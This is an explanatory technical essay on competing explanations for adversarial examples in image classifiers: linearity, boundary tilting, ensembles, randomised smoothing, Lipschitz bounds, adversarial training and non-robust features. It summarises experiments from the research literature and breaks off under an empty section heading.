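Linear models also tend to give confident answers to meaningless inputs. Apart from any constant terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, and so doubles the gaps between logits, which determine the probabilities. The model's answers therefore become more extreme as an input gets further from the data, even when the input is meaningless.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran their noise test on several kinds of model, again counting any probability above 50% for a single class as an error. The noise had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel.

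| Model | Confident answers to noise | Average confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with independent outputs, digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, digits | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The version with independent outputs gives each digit its own probability, and these need not add up to one, so it could have rejected every digit. It still accepted at least one in 68% of cases. The softmax function's lack of a "none of these" option is therefore only part of the cause.

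This noise suits the linear explanation well because it lies far from the data. A typical sample has the same $L_2$ norm as a completely white image, and about half of its pixel values are negative, whereas real digits have none below zero. But linearity alone can't account for the ranking, since the exactly linear model gave fewer confident answers than the deep network. Depth must also contribute, perhaps by making the logits change more steeply.

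Noise images also lie close to regions that the network confidently classifies as a particular class. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved CIFAR-10-sized noise one step towards a chosen class, the network detected that class 75.3% of the time on average. They also trained a maxout network to reject all plain noise without losing accuracy on digits, but it still misclassified noise altered by one FGSM step.

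Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, mapped these regions by starting from random noise and changing it until a network gave a class more than 90%. They measured how widely the resulting images spread with the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the main directions of spread. It equals the full number of dimensions when the variance is the same in all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images looked like noise and had a ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, though even the most robust had a ratio of about 250.

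The starting noise already spreads over nearly every dimension, so an image that needs only a small change will keep most of that spread. The ratio of 3,060 may mostly reflect how little the noise had to change. A linear softmax model would also have class regions that extend through every dimension, so the finding is compatible with the linear view but does not confirm it.

### Why RBF networks resist and are hard to train

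The RBF network gave no confident answers to noise because of the shape of its units. For one class, Goodfellow and colleagues write the probability as

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \exp\left((x - \mu)^\top \beta \, (x - \mu)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the template and $\beta$ is a matrix that makes the exponent negative everywhere except at the template. In the simplest case the exponent is minus the squared distance. The probability is then 1 at the template, 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at a distance of 2 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. A linear score keeps rising as an input moves further in the right direction, but an RBF unit loses confidence when the input moves away from the template in any direction.

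This protects the network from confident errors more than from errors in general. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, the shallow RBF network got 55.4% of digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unchanged digits. That low confidence would help a system that could decline to answer when unsure, but one that must always pick a digit would still get more than half wrong.

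Shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, because a digit that moves a few pixels to one side may end up far from its template. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to overcome this with deeper networks of RBF and similar quadratic units, but every version that resisted adversarial examples had a high error even on its training data. One likely reason is that these units have almost no gradient far from their templates. In the simplest case, the slope at distance $d$ is $-2d\,e^{-d^2}$, and at a distance of 4 its size is less than one millionth. Training therefore barely adjusts such a unit, whereas a linear unit has the same slope everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", though they hoped that better training methods would remove this trade-off.

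### Objections to the dimension argument

The value of $\epsilon m n$ does not by itself show whether a model is vulnerable, because the change in the score has to overcome the score that the model started with. With a constant term $b$, a linear model changes its label once the budget exceeds

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

In the worked example, the digit with a score of 4.9 has $\epsilon^* = 4.9 / 39.2 = 0.125$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels if the images and weights otherwise stay similar, so this ratio stays the same however many pixels there are.

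They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed changes with an $L_2$ norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many pixels.

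However, enlarging an image adds almost no information, since each new pixel mostly repeats its neighbours. In other data, the pixels may carry many separate details whose contributions to the score partly cancel. The score might then grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ while the effect of an attack grows in proportion to $n$, which would make larger inputs easier to attack. The experiment therefore shows that high dimension alone does not make a network vulnerable, but it does not rule out that high dimension contributes.

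Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which makes the image ambiguous to people too. Linear behaviour in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the model must also give weight to patterns that people ignore.

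A further objection is that adversarial perturbations look different in linear models and deep networks. The weights of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, so an attack on it adds a visible smear in the shape of the digits. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet looked like fine, meaningless noise. Tanay and Griffin therefore argued that the failure of linear models on MNIST explains little about deep networks.

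They suggested instead that a boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data without causing errors on normal images. For example, suppose one class lies at $(-1, 0)$ and the other at $(1, 0)$. The vertical boundary $x = 0$ is at a distance of 1 from both points. The tilted boundary $x + 10y = 0$ separates them equally well but is only about 0.1 away, and the shortest path across it is almost vertical, even though the data vary only horizontally. Both boundaries are linear, so the difference in vulnerability comes entirely from their angles.

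Linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples in some linear models, but it may not be the cause in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed the linear explanation, noted that a deep network can in principle keep its output constant around each training point and still give different points different labels, which a shallow linear model cannot do. For deep networks, the explanation therefore depends on what ordinary training produces, and only measurements of trained networks can show whether it is correct.

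### Testing linearity in trained networks

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary linearity by training small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay. They then attacked each network with FGSM at increasing strengths. The accuracy curves kept crossing, so the experiment could not link linearity to the number of errors. The confidence curves were clearly separate, and the researchers concluded that linearity contributes to high confidence in wrong answers. But weight decay shrinks the weights, which makes a function less steep without necessarily making it less linear, so the experiment mainly tested steepness.

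In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the final linear layer with one of two alternatives that have no linear weights and do not force the probabilities to add up to one. Both versions kept significantly higher accuracy under strong FGSM attacks, and their confidence fell as the attacks grew stronger. This is closer to what the linear explanation predicts. However, they changed two things at once, and they tested only FGSM, which they had chosen because it is weak, so a stronger attack might have removed the difference.

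Some later work assumes the linear explanation without testing it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a way of altering training images so that networks cannot learn useful patterns from them. As evidence that the altered images make a network more linear, the paper reports how much accuracy the network loses under FGSM. That measure can be wrong. In the 2018 curvature experiments, adversarial training made a network less curved, and so more linear, but the network lost less accuracy under FGSM than an ordinary one.

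Other measurements show that robust networks are often more linear than fragile ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces between images and found up to five times fewer over the same distance in robustly trained networks. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundaries between classes, especially close to the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites earlier evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust, and that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails.

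These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks fail because they are too linear. They don't conflict with the 2014 derivation, though, because the effect it predicts depends on how steep the function is, and a linear function can be steep or shallow. The evidence therefore favours a narrower version of the explanation, that ordinary networks are too steep in directions people ignore and close enough to linear for a single gradient step to find many of those directions.

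## The view that networks are averaged and regularised too little

Averaging and regularisation are standard remedies for overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its training sample or training run. The steepness that makes networks easy to fool might be one such accidental feature. If so, averaging several networks should cancel much of it, and stronger regularisation should keep it from developing.

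### What averaging can cancel

How well averaging removes the quirks of individual networks depends on how much of the input gradient the networks share. We can write the gradient of network $i$ as $g_i = s + u_i$, where $s$ is shared by all networks and $u_i$ is specific to network $i$. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so we can treat the $u_i$ as perpendicular to $s$ and to one another.

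If $s$ and every $u_i$ have the same length $a$, each network's gradient has length $\sqrt{2}\,a$. Averaging $M$ networks leaves $s$ untouched and shrinks the peculiar part to a length of $a/\sqrt{M}$. The mean gradient $\bar{g}$ is therefore shorter than a single network's gradient by the factor

$$\frac{\|\bar{g}\|}{\|g_i\|} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 1/M}{2}}$$

For twelve networks the factor is 0.736, which cuts the gradient by about 26%. As $M$ grows, the factor approaches 0.707, so no number of networks can cut the gradient by more than about 29%. If the networks are locally linear and the correct class keeps the same lead, an attacker needs a change 36% larger with twelve networks, and this figure rises towards 41% as more are added.

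The result depends heavily on the equal split. If the networks had nothing in common, averaging twelve of them would cut the gradient by 71%. If the shared part made up 90% of the squared length, the cut would be only 5%. Transfer suggests that the shared part is substantial, since an attack on one network can harm another only through something they have in common.

### The 2014 ensemble test

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging makes networks more robust by training an ensemble of twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with a different random seed for the starting weights, dropout masks and choice of training batches. When they designed perturbations of up to 0.25 per pixel against the whole ensemble, it misclassified 91.1% of the digits. A single maxout network had misclassified 89.4% under FGSM with the same perturbation limit, so the ensemble was no more robust than one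 network.

This rules out a large benefit but could easily have missed a modest one. For example, if a digit changes label at a budget of 0.1 for one network and at 0.136 for the ensemble, both fail at 0.25. The twelve networks also had the same design and training images, so they would have shared any quirk that comes from either.

In a second version of the test, Goodfellow and colleagues designed the perturbations against only one of the twelve networks, and the ensemble still got 87.9% wrong. This result is more informative because, if the networks' gradients had nothing in common, an attack on one member would have moved the average by only a twelfth of its effect on that member, as if the perturbation size had been about 0.02. Instead, the error rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%, which suggests that the twelve networks shared most of the weakness.

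### Bayesian averaging

A Bayesian average covers every possible setting $\theta$ of a network's weights, and counts each setting in proportion to its probability given the training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, and a handful of networks trained from different seeds is a common rough substitute.

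The integral gives equal weight to two settings that fit the training images equally well and had the same prior probability, even if one of them is fragile near those images. If nearly all good settings share a fragile direction, it will remain in the average, as $s$ did above.

The argument for Bayesian averaging is stronger for nonsensical inputs. Consider a linear model with two classes and a noise image whose score, across the plausible settings of the weights, follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A single setting with a score of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 88%. Multiplying every pixel by ten raises that score to 20 (ignoring any constant term) and the probability to almost 100%. But the standard deviation also rises to 20, and the roughly 16% of settings that favour the other class now favour it more strongly. The averaged probability therefore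 never rises above 84%, however much the pixels are scaled up.

This protection depends on the plausible networks classifying noise differently, and they may not. In the 2014 noise test, the maxout network classified 45.3% of its confident errors as 5s and none as 8s. If other networks also tend to classify noise as 5s, their average will remain confident. Goodfellow and colleagues reported no noise test for their ensemble.

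### Averaging over noisy copies of one input

Randomised smoothing averages one network's answers over many noisy copies of the same input. Let $f$ be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when random noise $\varepsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big)$$

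Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input to change this answer. If $f$ gives the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the label. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 0.84 and −1.28, and the guaranteed radius is 0.53.

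The proof finds the worst classifier consistent with the known probabilities. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change $\delta$. After the change, it gives the original class with probability $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumption about $f$. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

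Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label stays the same for any change to the image within the stated radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
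| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, already produces a change with an $L_2$ norm of 1.5. The noise is far larger, with a typical norm of 194 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it drowns out the attacker's change. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee.

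Smoothing does not change the labels a linear classifier gives. The noise is symmetrical, so more than half of the noisy copies fall on the same side of a flat boundary as the original image, and $g$ gives the same label as $f$. Smoothing can therefore move a boundary only where the boundary bends. Its success may be evidence for the nonlinear view, but part of the benefit may come from training the original network on noisy images, which practitioners normally also do.

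### Weight decay

Researchers have tested regularisation for longer. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear softmax classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, adding $\lambda \sum_i w_i^2 / k$ to the loss, where $k$ is the number of output units. They then measured the average distortion per pixel needed to make each classifier mislabel every training image.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Training error | Test error | Distortion needed |
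|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |

Increasing the weight decay ten-thousandfold raised the distortion needed to fool the linear classifiers by a factor of only 2.3, while the test error grew by a factor of 2.7. Training error also rose, which shows that the penalty went well beyond preventing overfitting and stopped the classifier from fitting the digits. A network with two hidden layers and very little weight decay was slightly more robust than the linear classifier with the least weight decay, needing a distortion of 0.065, and was far more accurate, with a test error of only 1.54%.

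Weight decay must have helped by changing the weights' relative sizes, and with them the direction of the boundary. If it had only halved every weight and the constant term of a linear classifier, the scores would have halved too, but the boundary wouldn't have moved and every image would have stayed the same distance from it.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits steepness directly. It is a number $L$ such that, for every input $x$ and every change $r$,

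$$\|f(x+r) - f(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the smallest valid $L$ is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU step never increases distances, so its bound is 1. The bounds of successive layers multiply. Szegedy and colleagues computed one for each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights, and their product is

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 790{,}000$$

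This leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have bounds of their own.

The smaller the bound $L$, the larger the change to an image that is guaranteed not to alter its label. If the correct logit leads by $m$, a change of length $\|r\|$ can reduce that lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|$, so the label cannot change while $\|r\|$ is below $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. With a lead of 10, this limit is about 7.1 for a bound of 1 and about 0.000009 for a bound of 790,000.

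A network can have a large bound without being vulnerable, because its layers may not all stretch the same change in the input by their maximum amounts. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10 and the product is 100, but the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true bound is 1. Szegedy and colleagues therefore said only that AlexNet's bounds were consistent with the blind spots they had found, not that the bounds explained them.

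Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that functions with low Lipschitz bounds can in principle be very robust. If images of different classes are always more than a distance $c$ apart, one can build a function that equals 1 at each training image of one class and −1 at each training image of the other, and changes linearly to 0 at a distance of $c/2$. Its slope never exceeds $2/c$, and its sign is correct within $c/2$ of every training image. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images differ from every image of another class by at least 0.392 in the max norm. For those images, such a function would withstand a budget of 0.196, or 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is more than six times the budget of 8 in the curvature tests. Huster and colleagues acknowledged that this function would probably generalise poorly to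 new images.

They also found that the product of layer bounds is a poor quantity to penalise. The function $|x|$ never has a slope steeper than 1, but a network has to build it as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ or something equivalent, which makes the product at least 2 under the max norm. More generally, along any straight line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope, plus the size of the slope at each end, cannot add up to more than twice the product. For $|x|$ the slope changes by 2 and has a size of 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and the product must be at least 2, and every further bend raises that minimum.

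A penalty on the product therefore discourages bends as well as steep slopes. This is a handicap because a classifier should be flat around each image and change between images, which requires many bends. When Huster and colleagues penalised the product in two-layer networks trained on MNIST, a stronger penalty enlarged the certified region only up to a point, and accuracy on clean digits fell. Extra layers helped little. The guarantees were about as weak on training digits as on new ones, which suggests underfitting. A tighter method that bounds two layers jointly gave better results, but it too becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that bend often.

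Averaging over noise also produces a Lipschitz bound, as *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) points out, and in this respect it is a form of regularisation. If a model is smoothed with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its class probabilities have an $L_2$ Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, which is about 1.6 for $\sigma = 0.5$. This holds however steep the original network is, so there is no need to multiply loose bounds layer by layer.

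### Adversarial training, L1 weight decay and random noise

Adversarial training penalises steepness only where it threatens to cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for logistic regression, with labels $y$ of $1$ or $-1$ and a score $s = w \cdot x + b$. The ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. The worst perturbation within a max-norm budget lowers $ys$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training on the worst case means minimising

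$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - ys}\right)$$

L1 weight decay instead adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the ordinary loss. In the earlier worked example, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ was 9.8. If an image has a score of 20 on the correct side, the adversarial loss is only about 0.00004, because the attack can't change the label. L1 weight decay with a coefficient of 0.25 would still add 9.8 to the loss.

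Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast in deep networks. They could train maxout networks adversarially with a budget of 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training digits. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but did not improve the test error. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the L1-regularised networks' error on adversarial inputs, so the comparison shows only that L1 decay was a poor regulariser.

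Their adversarial training gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on an FGSM version of it, and they recomputed the FGSM images as the network changed. Maxout networks gave these results under FGSM with a budget of 0.25:

| Training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random $\pm 0.25$ added to each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
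| Random amounts between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Random perturbations rarely cause errors because they almost never point in the directions that do. Training on random noise failed for the same reason, and more noisy training data would not have helped much.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. A larger maxout network with 1,600 units per layer overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. Adversarial training reduced this to an average of 0.78%. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2013, when they kept adding fresh adversarial examples for every layer of a small network. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for carefully applied dropout.

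These results partly support the regularisation view, because a change to training removed most of the errors. But adversarial training is a regulariser aimed at this particular failure, so its success does not show that networks lacked regularisation in general. The 17.9% error rate may also be too low, since the test used the same single-step attack as the training. Some later networks trained against single-step attacks had high accuracy under the single-step FGSM but none under the multi-step PGD. Perturbations made against the ordinary network also caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, so the two still shared some of the weakness.

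### Generative training

The original suggestion in 2014 was that networks fail because of "purely supervised" learning, in which they learn only to map images to labels. This is a more specific cause than a general lack of regularisation. A generative model also learns what the images look like, and so might be confident only on inputs that resemble real data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of digits perturbed by up to 0.25 per pixel.

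They chose this model because they could compute gradients through its classification process, and so attack the generative model itself instead of a separate classifier on top. As they acknowledged, testing one model with one large attack budget can't show whether generative training in general gives resistance. The result does show that learning to model the inputs is not enough by itself to give resistance. This is relevant to language models because their basic training is also generative.

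### Boundary tilting as overfitting

Tanay and Griffin made the strongest case that regularisation matters. They compared a linear classifier with the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The angle $\theta$ between the two weight vectors measures how far the boundary has tilted. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) showed that with two classes of equal size, whose average images are $i$ and $j$, the average distance from the training images to the boundary is

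$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j - i\|\cos\theta$$

Distances count as negative for misclassified images. If the average images are 10 apart, the average distance is 5 with no tilt and 0.87 with an 80-degree tilt.

Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary reduces accuracy only slightly. In one calculation by Tanay and Griffin, the data had a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary along the second direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the label of only 0.2% of the images.

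Weight decay controls the tilt through its effect on the loss. The score of an image equals its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector, $\|w\|$. The classifier used the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - ys)$, which is zero for any image with a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If weight decay keeps $\|w\|$ small, almost every image scores below 1, and the loss falls whenever the average distance grows. If $\|w\|$ can grow freely, correctly classified images soon stop contributing to the loss. Training then turns the boundary to fit the few images that are still misclassified, even if this brings it much closer to all the others.

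Tanay and Griffin saw this happen when they separated 3s from 7s. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Their formula implies that the larger tilt cuts the average distance to about an eighth. The test error was lowest at intermediate settings. At the weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

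They also returned to their artificial problem with black and white half-images, in which the classifier had no adversarial examples, and replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise. A regularised classifier did not fit the corrupted images and tilted by about 3 degrees. An unregularised one fitted all of them and tilted by about 87 degrees. Barely visible changes that looked like meaningless noise could then fool the unregularised classifier, much like those that had fooled GoogLeNet. This result weakened their earlier argument that linear classifiers and deep networks have different kinds of adversarial examples. They suggested that deep networks fail through a nonlinear version of the same overfitting.

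Weight decay prevented the tilt only when the classifier worked directly on pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel to a standard spread, the best classifier had a test error of 1.2% but a tilt of about 86 degrees. Rescaling magnifies the pixels that barely vary, so a modest weight on one of these rescaled pixels corresponds to a huge weight on the original. After a related transformation called whitening, the tilt was 90 degrees to the precision reported, and a change of length about $10^{-18}$ was enough to alter a label. The later layers of a deep network also work on transformed inputs, so ordinary weight decay may fail there for the same reason. Tanay and Griffin said they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

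Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, as *The Dimpled Manifold Model* notes, but other researchers have extended their account. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) stresses that when images occupy a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off that surface, and a boundary that separates the images well may misclassify points just beside them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little. This would explain why adversarial training succeeds where general penalties on the weights do not.

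Overfitting explains transfer less well. A boundary that tilts to fit a few odd images should tilt differently when the training images are different, yet enlarged attacks transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Tilt is also not always a mistake. The classifier of 3s and 7s with the lowest test error was still tilted, mostly along directions in which the data vary widely, and removing all the tilt would have made it less accurate.

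### Averaging inside a single network

Training may also favour fragile solutions even when the network does not overfit. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, whose centres all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and lie at right angles to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent from very small weights classifies almost all new data correctly, but that each of its hidden units responds to the average of all the cluster centres in one class. "Averaging" here means blending features within one network, not combining several networks.

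A simple calculation shows why the blend is fragile. Apart from an overall scale, the network's output is the sum of the input's dot products with the positive centres, minus the corresponding sum for the negative centres, wherever both kinds of unit are active. An input at a positive centre has a score of $d$. The attacker moves it away from all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones at once. A step of length $\delta$ in this direction lowers the score by $\delta\sqrt{kd}$, so the label changes at

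$$\delta = \frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, this is 17.5. The point midway between two centres is 39 from each, so a much more robust classifier is possible. It would give each cluster its own unit, active only near that cluster, so that small steps towards many other clusters would no longer add up. In general, such a network can withstand changes of order $\sqrt{d}$.

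More detailed labels led gradient descent to this robust solution. Li and colleagues proved that when a network is trained to name the cluster, and the clusters are grouped into two classes only afterwards, each unit learns a single centre. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either all ten classes or two groups of five, and tested both kinds of network on the two-group task. The networks trained on ten classes were more accurate under PGD attacks on both datasets. But finer labels do not solve the problem, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in earlier experiments were also trained on ten classes and still failed on nearly every attacked image.

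The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, far beyond any real set of images, so the experiments are better evidence that something similar happens in practice. If it does, neither averaging nor regularisation would help much. Networks trained from different seeds all end close to the same blend, so their gradients are nearly the same and averaging them cancels little. Strong weight decay pulls a linear classifier towards the nearest centroid classifier, whose weights point in the same direction as the blended network's when the two classes have equally many clusters. On these data, a network with a nonlinear boundary can withstand changes larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{k}$ than the nearest centroid classifier, which may be the most robust linear classifier by Tanay and Griffin's measure.

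## Later rivals: fragile but useful features, and features that share directions

More data or better regularisation could in principle fix overfitting, but two later explanations imply that adversarial examples would remain even with unlimited data. One traces them to patterns that predict the label but that people do not see, and the other to the way networks fit many features into few dimensions.

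### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that are informative but easy to reverse. They defined a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from the input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

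$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

For example, suppose each input consists of two independent measurements that follow bell curves. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the first gives the right class 84% of the time and the second 98%, so the second is the more useful feature. But if an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2, the second's average can change sign, while the first's falls only from 1 to 0.8, so only the first is robust.

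Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this kind, where the classes have averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier returns the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In the example, it weights the first measurement by 1 and the second by 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but a shift of 0.2 cuts its accuracy to 9%. A classifier that uses only the first measurement falls from 84% to 79% under the same shift.

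The fragile classifier in this example is exactly linear, so the explanation is compatible with the linear view. It also explains why a network's output would change steeply in directions that people ignore, since those directions carry real information about the label. In the same analysis, adversarial training gives less weight to low-variance directions because it treats them as noisier than they are.

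### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features, starting with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They chose a new class for each training image and used PGD to alter the image so that the network's prediction moved towards that class. The changes had an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.5, equivalent to about 2 steps per value on the 0-to-255 scale. They gave each altered image its new label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "frog". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on photographs from ImageNet sorted into nine groups of animals.

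| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its new label, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. The fixed version is a harder test because every dog, for instance, gets the same wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would mislabel ordinary dogs too. The score of 43.7% therefore shows that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images and help to predict their true classes.

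This is difficult to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples come from overfitting. If the boundary had tilted only to fit a few odd training images, a second network trained on images perturbed across it should learn nothing that helps it classify new images.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild every training image, starting from an unrelated image and changing it until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer as the original. The rebuilt images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way.

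| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | $L_2$ budget 0.25 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, and the control with an ordinary network shows that the rebuilding process did not cause the gain. But at the larger budget, the new network had less than a third of the accuracy of an adversarially trained one.

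Fragile features could also explain transfer, because networks trained separately on similar data would learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version of the relabelled images. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Replies to the experiment

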